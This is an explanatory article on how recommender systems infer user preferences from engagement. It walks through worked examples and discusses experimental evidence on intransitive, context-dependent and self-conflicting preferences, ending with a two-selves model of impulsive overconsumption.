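# Recommenders that treat users as having fixed, consistent preferences, and what happens when preferences conflict and change

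## How a recommender infers what its users want

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders order the posts on social networks, pick the next clip in video apps and suggest items in shops and music services. Many of the largest rank items by expected engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time and session length. Their designers build a user model, the part of the system that uses a record of what a person has done to predict what they will engage with next.

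Predicted behaviour is a good guide to what someone wants only if that person has one consistent, stable set of preferences and acts on it. Critics of engagement ranking doubt that people are like this, and some argue that assuming they are eventually confines users to a narrow range of content. Both claims depend on how recommenders work.

### From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, LinkedIn engineers Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the model that now ranks most of the feed's traffic, on a network of 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, the software collects hundreds of candidate posts from several sources. It then loads her last 1,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of one post) and what she did in response to each. Posts that got a response are overrepresented in this record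 because LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the impressions that drew no click.

A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, processes this alternating sequence of posts and actions in time order. For each candidate post, it estimates separate probabilities that the member will linger beyond a set time, like, comment or share. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products and sorts the posts by the total. It then applies some further business rules and shows the member her feed. The system logs how she responds, and LinkedIn updates the model on the new entries every day. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape the behaviour used to train later ones.

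Besides behaviour, the model uses each post's popularity and a numerical summary of the member's profile, which is particularly useful for people with fewer than ten past actions. Hertel and colleagues define a post's predicted relevance as the likelihood that the member will click, like, comment or share. They also use engagement to evaluate the model, judging it better than the old one because time spent rose by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52% in online A/B tests. A post that holds someone's attention against her better judgement counts towards those gains like any other.

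The "For You" feed on X works in much the same way. The notes to its published code (X, 2026) list fifteen actions for which the model predicts a probability. Four are negative, such as blocking the author or marking the post "not interested", and the notes give blocks, mutes and reports a negative weight. The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −20 (invented figures). A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. A more argumentative post with chances of 4%, 4% and 0.4% scores 0.04 + 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.16 and ranks higher, despite having fewer than half the expected likes and four times the expected blocks. Whoever sets the weights decides how much each action reveals about what people want. X left the real values out of its January 2026 code release, as VentureBeat's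 *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported.

### Expected utility and revealed preference

This kind of inference would work for a person who is what economists and philosophers call an expected-utility maximiser. For such an agent, every outcome has a number on a single scale, its utility, and the agent always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. A 60% chance of a video worth 10 (and otherwise nothing) averages 6, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed video worth 5. LessWrong's *Expected Utility* recounts how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms that underlie this model.

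Two of the axioms are directly relevant to recommenders. Completeness requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out being unable to compare them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers documentaries to comedies, and comedies to prank clips, also prefers documentaries to prank clips. The other two axioms, continuity and independence, concern gambles.

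None of the axioms involves time. A person could satisfy all four on Monday and again on Tuesday with a different scale. Recommending from last month's clicks therefore requires an assumption that the theorem doesn't supply, which is that the scale stays the same between the click and the next recommendation, whatever the hour and whatever else is on the screen. X has built part of this assumption into its ranking model, which scores each post independently of the other posts being ranked. X says it does this to keep scores consistent so that it can store and reuse them, but the design also leaves out any influence of the alternatives on the user's response to a post.

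Even if a person's preference scale were perfectly stable and consistent, an observer could not see it directly. Revealed preference is the assumption that a person's choices show what that person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is not identical with them. On that view, a choice is evidence of a preference, and evidence can mislead. A later version of the entry cites recent defences of revealed preference, at least for empirical economics, and notes that many authors do not think rationality requires completeness.

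Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms rely on revealed preference almost everywhere and that it is the wrong foundation. They imagine a party guest who nearly empties the bowl of potato chips in front of him before he notices. The host could reasonably conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right, so the host cannot tell whether to refill it just from how much the guest eats.

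Kleinberg and colleagues also explain when the inference is sound. If a user's deliberate, forward-looking self made every decision in their model, she would stay longer only when she benefited more, so a longer session would mean a happier user. The inference can fail when an impulsive self makes some of the decisions. The platform's only goal in their model is its users' welfare, so the error doesn't come from pursuing advertising revenue. There is plenty of evidence that real people depart from the ideal of fully deliberate choice, but how often they do is a question for experiments.

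### Where the assumption enters the mathematics

Matrix factorisation, which became prominent through a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations, shows the assumption of fixed, consistent preferences in its simplest form. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) represent each user by a vector *p* and each item by a vector *q* of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. Each position stands for a quality that the software finds in the data, such as how serious a film is. The item's entry measures how much of that quality the item has, and the user's entry measures how much the user likes it. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. The model is fitted by finding the vectors that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and recorded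 ratings, with a penalty on large entries to prevent it from memorising the data. Koren and colleagues also correct for how generously each user rates and how well each film is generally rated. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average, the starting estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9.

The model has only one *p* per user, so it treats each user's preferences as consistent and stable. Suppose a service has two kinds of video, documentaries with the vector (1, 0) and prank clips with the vector (0, 1). Three people each see twenty videos of each kind, spread evenly over the day and over January and February, and each person clicks on ten of each kind. Leaving aside the penalty and the corrections, the best-fitting vector is the same for all three.

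| User | What the user clicks on | Fitted vector | Predicted chance of a click on a prank clip, last night of February | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Documentaries by day, prank clips at night | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ben | Documentaries in January, prank clips in February | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cai | Half of each kind, at any hour | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only Cai has the fixed, consistent preferences that the model assumes. Ana's preferences vary with the moment and Ben's have changed over time, but the model represents each of them with a single vector that averages over those differences. Ana's vector would also stay the same if she regretted watching every prank clip by morning.

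In the original Netflix data, people stated their opinions by giving stars. Many services have no ratings and must use implicit feedback, meaning purchases, viewing or browsing. Koren and colleagues explain that such systems record only whether a user "probably likes the product" or is "probably not interested", with a degree of confidence that grows with how long or how often the person watched. They reason that one event may be an accident, while a recurring one more likely reflects the user's opinion. This is a sensible way to handle noise, but it fails for the guest with the chips, because each further handful would raise the host's confidence that he wants more.

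A bandit algorithm makes the same assumption while choosing what to show. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds must divide his coins between trying them out and playing the best one so far. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the articles on Yahoo's front page as the machines and clicks as the winnings. They assumed that an article's expected click rate is linear in features of the user and the article, with unknown but fixed coefficients. The system observes responses only to articles it shows, so it has to explore, which means showing articles it is unsure about in order to learn. Their algorithm, LinUCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and shows the article with the highest total. On a log of more than 33 million events,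 it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the features.

With one user and a single feature fixed at 1, the formulas are simple enough to check by hand. After *n* showings, the estimate is the number of clicks divided by *n* + 1, and the uncertainty bonus is a constant, here 1, divided by the square root of *n* + 1. Suppose Ben has clicked on forty of the fifty prank clips he has seen and fifteen of the fifty documentaries. Prank clips score 0.78 + 0.14 = 0.92 and documentaries 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.43. Ben then tires of prank clips and stops clicking on them. The algorithm shows him 67 more before their score falls below that of the documentaries. By then its estimate for prank clips is still 0.34, although Ben no longer clicks on any, and the uncertainty bonus has fallen from 0.14 to 0.09 because it depends only on the number of showings.

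Ben does eventually get his documentaries. A model that assumes fixed preferences can still adapt, though slowly, to a user whose preferences change, as long as his clicks reflect what he wants. Ana is worse off because she keeps clicking on clips she regrets, and no amount of further data will correct the model's estimate of what she wants.

### Three senses of "static"

Researchers call models like these static, but the word covers three assumptions, and a system can drop one and keep the others.

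The simplest assumption is that taste is fixed, so the numbers that describe a user never change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, find this assumption in matrix factorisation, in the contextual bandit and in most of the deep-learning methods that descend from matrix factorisation. Shirali (2022), in *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process*, states it as a formal condition that a user's feedback depends only on the user's vector and the item's vector, and acknowledges that this holds only approximately in practice. Engineers relax the assumption by refitting their models on fresh data.

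Models of outside drift assume that users' tastes change independently of the recommendations. The classic case is Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, which turns the user vector *p* into a function of time, *p*(*t*). Working on more than 100 million dated Netflix ratings, Koren found that discounting old ratings made predictions worse, even though tastes had changed, because much of the old preference persists and old ratings still help to relate one film or user to another. He therefore modelled the changes explicitly. The causes he lists include changes in the family, the seasons, gradual shifts in taste and several people sharing an account (so an "inconsistent" user may be two consistent ones), but not the recommender. Koren does not try to extrapolate future preferences. His *p*(*t*) depends only on time, so the model has no term for induced drift, the part of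 the change that the recommendations themselves cause.

The remaining assumption, which concerns the objective rather than the user model, is that whatever the user does now is what she wants now. A system can update its model of her every second and still assume this, because the updates change only its prediction of her behaviour.

The newest published systems mostly no longer assume that a user's taste is fixed. LinkedIn computes its representation of a member from her recent history at each visit, so a change like Ben's switch to prank clips would show up within days, perhaps within minutes. ByteDance has gone further with Douyin, its Chinese video app, for which *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2025) models behaviour sequences 10,000 items long. At Kuaishou, a rival app, *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026)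 predicts the sequence of a user's actions over time, rejecting the practice of treating a video as a single thing she either likes or doesn't. Kuaishou also uses generative recommenders, which produce the next item directly instead of picking it from a shortlist. The recommender described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compresses a user's lifelong record of behaviour into a summary of her interests.

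A sequence model could in principle handle Ana too, if her history contains enough nights and mornings to tell them apart. The LinkedIn logs show that behaviour varies by session. When members spend more than 15 seconds on the first post of a session, they are more likely to do the same on later posts in that session. Hertel and colleagues regard this as a nuisance, because the system would not have those earlier responses when it ranks a whole list at once. They therefore shuffle the order of posts within each session during training. The pattern may only reflect how much time the member had that day.

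It is harder to tell whether recommenders account for outside drift. A model trained on sequences of posts and responses may learn that people respond differently to something after seeing a lot of it, and Lankireddy and colleagues accept that such systems implicitly learn how tastes change. But LinkedIn's ranking score adds up a member's predicted responses to the current post, with no term for how that post will affect their later responses. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximize total reward over many steps, can account for such effects, though the reward is commonly still engagement.

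Nearly all recommenders still infer users' preferences from their behaviour. *OneRec* (2025), an earlier account of Kuaishou's generative system, reports success as a 1.6% increase in watch time. The later technical report calls the reward design "still very rudimentary". For Kuaishou's advertising system, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, update their model continually because markets are "non-stationary". They optimise it for business value, giving purchases more weight than clicks and high-value users more weight than others. A platform can run such a system without assuming that behaviour reveals what people want, unless it claims that the result serves them.

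### Narrowing and traps

The best-known criticism of recommenders is that they trap people in a "filter bubble", but the phrase conflates two different things. The paper by Lankireddy and colleagues uses it in the introduction to mean that the system recommends a smaller set of content over time, and in the results to mean that users' preferences have become polarised. Exposure narrowing is a fall in the variety of content that a user sees, and taste narrowing is a fall in the variety that a user wants. A cook who still cares about politics but now gets only recipes has experienced exposure narrowing without taste narrowing. Someone who has lost interest in politics while the feed keeps offering it has experienced only taste narrowing.

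Neither amounts to being trapped. A birdwatcher whose feed is all birds, and who would choose it again after thinking it over, has a narrow feed and no complaint. To speak of a trap, three conditions have to hold together:

- The user's exposure is narrow, against some stated comparison, such as a feed in order of time or what the user picks unaided.
- It is narrower than the user would want on reflection. That is a fact about considered preference, so engagement data alone cannot establish it; someone has to ask the user, or find a measure that does not assume the answer.
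- It is hard to leave. If a few searches or presses of "not interested" restore the variety, the user has a bad feed and an easy remedy.

The definition leaves out some real harms. Ana can spend every evening watching prank clips of fifty different kinds, mixed with sport, music and news, and regret it all even though her feed is never narrow. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this kind of over-consumption, which does not require a narrow feed.

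## Experiments and surveys on inconsistent and changing preferences

Ana and Ben are invented. For more than fifty years, psychologists and economists have studied whether real people resemble them, mostly using gambles and films rather than feeds.

If a subscriber picks a thriller over a documentary on Tuesday and makes the opposite choice on Friday, the change of mind can have several causes.

- The switch may be noise. She likes the two films about equally, or wasn't paying attention, and another Tuesday might have gone the other way.
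- Her choice may depend on context, such as the hour, her company or the other films on the screen. In the same circumstances she would choose the same film again.
- She may have a self-control conflict. She thought the documentary the better choice on both days and gave in to the thriller on Tuesday.
- Her taste may have drifted between Tuesday and Friday, and it need not drift back.

The service's log contains the same two entries in all four cases. An experimenter can learn more by repeating a choice, changing the alternatives or asking people to decide in advance.

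### Preferences that run in a circle

The classic experiments on consistency test transitivity, the axiom that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, suspected that people violate this axiom when they compare options one feature at a time. He imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than three points, she chooses the one with the higher IQ, and otherwise the one with more experience. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and those with lower IQs have more experience, she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

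Tversky designed five gambles to follow this pattern, each with a slightly higher chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. He showed the chance of winning as a black sector on a disc, so that participants couldn't calculate exact average payoffs. From 18 Harvard undergraduates, he selected eight whose first choices suggested circular preferences. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles twenty times. They knew that at the end of each session they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money. Tversky concluded that five of the eight violated transitivity. The table shows the gambles and how often the third participant chose each one, with counts calculated from Tversky's published proportions.

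| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value | Times chosen, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 | 46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 | 42 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 | 45 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 | 36 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 | 31 |

This person usually chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, taking *a* over *b* in 75% of trials, *b* over *c* in 80%, *c* over *d* in 95% and *d* over *e* every time. But when choosing between *a* and *e*, where the difference in odds was obvious, the same person took *e* in 75% of trials. A recommender that scored each gamble by how often this person chose it would rank *a* first and *e* last, which is the wrong order when only those two are offered.

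As Tversky notes, any model that gives each option a single value, independent of the other options, implies transitive choices, so it cannot represent circular preferences. Ranking systems like X's, which score each post without regard to the others, have the same limit, and better estimates of the scores would not remove it.

In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants. Tversky again selected the students whose early choices fitted his pattern, 15 out of 36. In their later choices, 31% of the triples were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected if their preferences were transitive. None of the 15 realised that they had contradicted themselves, and a few flatly denied that they could have. If a platform asked its users whether their choices were consistent, they would probably say yes even when the choices weren't.

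Tversky picked both the options and the participants to test whether he could reliably produce circular preferences, and he did not claim that they are common. Among 36 other students, 13 met his criterion for a potential circle with the original gambles, but only six did when he set the odds further apart.

### Circles or fluctuating preferences

Later psychologists doubted that most of the circular preferences Tversky reported were real. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet and begins to question her rationality. Two times out of three, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. But she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays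 and Fridays, so her ranking on any given day is consistent.

Tversky had counted a person as preferring *x* to *y* if they chose *x* more than half the time. The adviser fails that test although she never has a circular preference. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether a person could be choosing from a consistent ranking every time, though not always the same one. If so, the probabilities must satisfy

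P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1

for any three options. Tversky's third participant shows why. This person took *a* over *d* in 60% of trials and *d* over *e* in all of them. Any ranking that put *a* above *d* must then also have put *a* above *e*, so *a* should have beaten *e* at least 60% of the time. It did so 25% of the time, and the sum comes to 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35.

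The first participant, whom Tversky also counted as intransitive, is a weaker case. This person chose *a* over *d* in 45% of trials and *d* over *e* in 85%, so if their preferences were consistent, they should have chosen *a* over *e* at least six times in twenty. They did so three times, but a shortfall of that size can easily arise by chance. On the new test, only the third participant's choices clearly rule out fluctuating but consistent preferences, and one other participant's are borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices, a second set of cash gambles and a set with gift certificates as prizes. Only one student violated the condition significantly, in both cash sets but not with the gift certificates.

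Regenwetter and colleagues argue that apparently inconsistent choices can vary for a reason, although this is often taken as showing that the inconsistency is random noise. The adviser's choices, for example, depend on the day of the week, which her student could have discovered by recording the day. Random noise is a separate objection to the claimed cases of intransitivity. *Risky decision making*, a later paper on the same dispute, faults those cases for not properly allowing for a mixture of true preferences, with or without response errors. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, likewise trace the controversy to Tversky's statistics, which did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

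Noise harms a recommender much less than fluctuation that has a hidden cause. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz, 2021) gives each user a probability of liking each item and treats every rating as a random draw, because users "are not fully consistent in their ratings". Suppose someone likes a certain kind of clip 70% of the time. An estimate from 20 showings will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and one from 500 showings by about 2. Even with a long record, the model will never predict her next response correctly more than 70% of the time, but its estimate of her taste will be about right.

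More data would not help the student in the same way. If he averages over the week, all three meeting places come out equal, however many meetings he adds. He can predict every choice if he records the day. The same goes for Ana and the hour of the day.

Later analysis supports part of Tversky's conclusion. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) reanalysed his data together with six replications. They fitted a model in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in odds, so the value of a gamble depends on the alternative. About 30% of participants made the kind of circular choices the model predicts. A transitive model also fitted the choices of a third of these participants well, leaving about a fifth of all participants as clear cases. Many of the consistent participants had apparently looked only at the prize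 or only at the odds, so consistency is not a sign of careful thought.

The two groups disagree partly about whether preferences themselves vary. Ranyard and colleagues keep Tversky's more-than-half standard because they assume that a person's underlying preference between two gambles stays the same in a fixed setting and only the choices fluctuate. Regenwetter and colleagues allow that the preference may change. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data from 18 students, Ranyard and colleagues find four circular patterns but concede that three are inconclusive.

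Other gambles produce circular preferences more readily. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) used sets of three lotteries in which the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. In an invented example, each lottery has three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but the first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings of prizes, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will have circular preferences without making a mistake. Butler and Pogrebna report that a circle can be the most common pattern over their lotteries, even after considering explanations based on random but transitive choice. They also found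 systematic violations of the rule that a person's choice from a small set should agree with her choice from a larger one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a feed. Tversky conjectured, using political campaigns as an illustration, that people compare options feature by feature when the display makes that easy, and value each option separately when they see them one at a time. If he was right, a page of thumbnails should produce more circular choices than an app that plays one video after another. The experiments give good reason to think that some people's choices depend on the alternatives, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens on a phone.

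### Choosing for later and choosing for now

Self-control conflicts should make people choose differently for now than for later. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman found this with films in a 1999 laboratory experiment. People choosing a film to watch immediately put more weight on immediate pleasure, and less on lasting value, than people choosing one to watch later.

That experiment inspired Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, to look for the same pattern among paying customers. Records of DVD rental by post capture both kinds of decision. Customers of Quickflix, an Australian company, queued films to rent for some future evening, and once the discs arrived, they chose what to watch that night. On the most popular plan, they could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked without late fees. Milkman and colleagues obtained the records of all 4,474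 customers who used that plan between March and June 2006 and rented 101,545 discs.

They measured how far each film was a "should" film, such as a documentary, or a "want" film, such as an action film, using scores from 145 American volunteers who had rated films separately on each quality. Five hundred of the rated films were also in Quickflix's database, and these had an average of about nine raters each.

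The same customer kept a film longer the closer it was to the "should" end of the scale. Customers were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of their rental order if they had rented the more highbrow one first, but this effect was small. The probability of a reversal rose by 1.3% from a baseline of 12%. Even if that means percentage points, it is one extra reversal in about 77 pairs.

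The delay may have causes other than weak self-control. A long documentary may need a free evening, and the records give the dates when people returned discs, not when they watched them. Milkman and colleagues reply that if customers had good reasons to keep highbrow films longer, experience should not change the habit, yet the extra time shrank as the same customers rented more films. They infer that people learn about their own weakness and get better at curbing it. But some customers may just have learned to stop ordering documentaries they never watched, which would reduce the extra time without any gain in self-control.

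People who accept limits on their own later choices provide more direct evidence of conflicting preferences. Milkman and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Ashraf and colleagues offered former clients of a Philippine bank a savings account designed to hold them to their plans. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present were more likely than other women to accept. An expected-utility maximiser with a single, stable set of preferences would have no use for such an account, because she would never need protection from her own later choices.

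This kind of inconsistency is worse for a user model than noise. Quickflix could have built one model of a customer from her queue and another from the order of her returns, and the two would have given different estimates of her preference for documentaries. A streaming or short-video service removes most of the delay between choosing and watching, so its log consists largely of choices for right now. Errors in those choices do not cancel out, because they are biased in the same direction every evening. Adding the hour, the day and everything else on the screen to the model would only make it predict those errors more accurately.

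The queue may not reflect what people really prefer, since some may enjoy action films without reservation and order documentaries to feel cultured. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, separate the two cases by what a person thinks of her own preference. A guilty pleasure is something she likes but wishes she didn't. The reverse also occurs. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them. They argue that such attitudes are more stable than everyday preferences, since passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy.

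Ashton and Franklin make their argument without data, and they acknowledge that people's answers to questions can be inaccurate and depend on the wording. But the rental records don't show which customers considered their action films guilty pleasures, because nobody asked them. Kleinberg and colleagues later modeled browsing as a conflict between two selves, and some experimenters run satisfaction surveys alongside live feeds to learn what the logs don't record.

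### Tastes that change and tastes that last

Koren's Netflix study found that tastes changed but that discounting old ratings made predictions worse, which gives some support both to the view that tastes drift and to the view that they last. Discounting may have failed because it helps a model track drift but leaves less data to average out noise. In the example of the user who likes a clip 70% of the time, estimates based on only the last 20 showings soon reflect a change in her taste, but they are off by 10 points even when nothing has changed. Using the last 500 showings cuts that error to 2 points but mixes last year's taste with this year's.

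Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2015) argue in *Consistence beats causality in recommender systems* that people's choices of films, music and food mostly reflect lasting interests, and that a science-fiction fan can watch two films in either order. They accept that order matters for some other things, such as textbooks. Someone who has finished a textbook on algorithms doesn't need the introduction to data structures that comes before it.

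Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. A standard method recommends item *i* to someone who has chosen item *j* if the link from *j* to *i*, through the people who chose both, is strong. Their method adds the strength of the link from *i* back to *j*, so an item scores best when both links are strong. They tested it on data from Netflix, MovieLens, Amazon and the music site Rate Your Music, hiding a tenth of the users' choices and checking how well the algorithm recovered them. On the Netflix data, the standard method ranked a film the user had chosen above one she hadn't 88.6% of the time, and the new method did so 90.6% of the time. A version with two adjustable settings reached 91.7%.

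The predictions are good, but they show little about whether preferences drift, because Zhu and colleagues picked the hidden tenth at random and not by date. A random tenth of Ben's clicks would include some documentaries from January and some prank clips from February. The algorithm, trained on the rest, would rank both kinds above the cookery and football videos he never clicks on. It would score well and still offer him documentaries on the last night of February. A test of stability would have to train the algorithm on clicks from January and use it to predict clicks in February.

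Part of the gain may also be unrelated to stable interests, because on Netflix the new algorithm recommended less popular films than the standard one. An average of 316 users had chosen each film it recommended, against 398 for the standard algorithm. About 2.7% of the films in its lists of fifty came from the hidden set, and a rival method with a similar leaning towards obscure films did just as well.

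Huleihel and colleagues argue the opposite, that algorithms which ignore changing tastes will fail in practice. They cite earlier work for this claim and do not measure drift in people. Their model does precisely distinguish noise from drift. Each user belongs to a type, and users of the same type have similar probabilities of liking each item. Noise is variation in a user's responses while she stays in one type, and drift is the change in her probabilities when she moves to another.

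In the model, drift in one user's preferences can also worsen other users' recommendations, which other kinds of inconsistency need not do. In collaborative filtering, the system recommends to each person what similar people have liked. If one person's preferences change and the system doesn't detect it, her new responses distort the recommendations to everyone still grouped with her. The algorithm of Huleihel and colleagues guards against this by showing its users a batch of random items from time to time and regrouping them by how often their responses agree. It excludes anyone who has switched groups from its targeted recommendations until it next restarts.

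Unexpectedly, the algorithm beat static ones even when preferences did not change. So when a platform's predictions improve after it switches to a model that adapts over time, the improvement alone does not prove that its users' preferences were changing.

Even when tastes have clearly changed, the cause is still uncertain. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned more about them, they have changed, or it has trained them to behave in ways that serve its objective. People's behavior and preferences affect each other, so someone may come to enjoy prank clips by watching them. Koren's dated ratings show when a viewer's tastes changed, but not what she would have come to like if Netflix had recommended other films. To isolate the changes a recommender caused, researchers need either a comparison group that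 saw different recommendations or a model of how tastes respond to what people see.

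## A mathematical model of users who keep watching what they do not value

A recommender can serve people badly even if their tastes never change. Ana's tastes stay the same, yet every morning she regrets the prank clips she watched. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of users like her to study what a platform can learn from how long they stay. The model leaves out the profit motive, which is another explanation for bad feeds.

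### The wanted part and the overrun

In the model, a user watches one item after another, and two selves share control over when she stops. Her considered self looks ahead and knows what she wants from the evening. Her impulsive self only reacts to the item in front of her. Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her considered self, for as long as that self is still interested.
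- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her considered self still has something to gain from another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self. If it does, she goes straight on to the next item without asking herself whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the content's span and *p* its moreishness, like that of a snack that is hard to stop eating.

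A session begins with a wanted part, during which her considered self is still gaining. The first item always belongs to this part, the second does with probability *q*, the third with probability *q*², and so on, so its expected length is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Each item gives her *v* on average, and she gives up *W* to watch it, so the wanted part is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*). Her impulsive self may be active here too, but this makes no difference because both selves want to stay.

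Then comes the overrun. Her considered self has had enough, but it can act only after an item that leaves the impulsive self cold. With probability *p*, the last wanted item pulls her into at least one unwanted item, with probability *p*² into at least two, and so on. The expected overrun is *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*) items. She gains nothing from them and loses *W* each time. Adding the two parts gives

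expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Her considered self also decides whether to open the app, taking the likely overrun into account. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away, and her session length and utility are both zero. She may stay away because the content is dull (*v* is below *W*), or because she likes it and knows she won't be able to stop. The model can therefore describe someone who avoids an app for weeks and then spends a whole evening on it.

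### Equal sessions with opposite outcomes

Suppose *W* = 1 and *v* = 3, so each wanted item leaves the user better off by 2. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish. The last row shows what happens if it extends her interest instead.

| *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
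| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10/11 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | she stays away | she stays away | 0 | 0 |
| 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 |

A platform that measured only session length would count each of the first three increases in moreishness as an improvement, and would then lose the user altogether. At *p* = 0.92, a visit would last 16.5 items on average and leave her worse off by 1.5, so she does not visit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They prove that, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user a utility of exactly zero, the same as if the platform did not exist.

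In the last row, sessions are also 15 items long, but the user wants every item and her utility is 30. We can't tell this feed from the one that gives her no utility by average session length alone. Similarly, the rise in time spent under LinkedIn's new ranking model could, by itself, come from either kind of change.

The table also shows that the overrun grows much faster when *p* is already high. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 adds one unwanted item, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 10/11, an increase of less than one percentage point. A small design change that has little effect on a mildly moreish platform can therefore add many unwanted items on a very moreish one. Autoplay, for example, raises *p* by giving the considered self fewer chances to step in.

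Content that grips people is often also more enjoyable, so Kleinberg and colleagues consider a platform on which value rises along with moreishness. If *v* = 3 + *p* in the example above, the user is best off at *p* = 0.55, where her sessions average 6.2 items and her utility is 11.5, compared with 10 for content with no moreishness at all. Beyond that point, her utility falls as her sessions get longer, and at *p* = 0.94, where sessions are longest at an average of 19.7 items, her utility is again zero. A platform that started with dull, harmless content and kept adjusting it to increase engagement would therefore help its users at first and then harm them, while engagement rose throughout.

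### When engagement is a good guide

Whether engagement misleads the platform depends on the content available to it. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this content as a set of possible combinations of *p*, *q* and *v*, which they call the content manifold. The platform can't see these numbers. It can only change observable features of its content, such as topic or length, and measure how long people stay.

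In the model, if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best feed for the user, it must be more moreish than the best feed, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. If it is no more moreish, its extra length must come from a longer span. And if it holds the user's interest for longer but leaves her worse off than the best feed would, each item must be worth less to her.

A user can watch for longer and gain less even if she never acts on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. One set of videos has *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, so she watches five on average and gains 10. Another spreads the same instructions over more videos, with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, so she watches ten on average and gains 5. Her considered self makes every decision in both cases, but a platform that optimizes for time spent still picks the worse videos. Longer sessions reliably indicate a happier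 user only if she is acting deliberately and the value of each item hasn't fallen.

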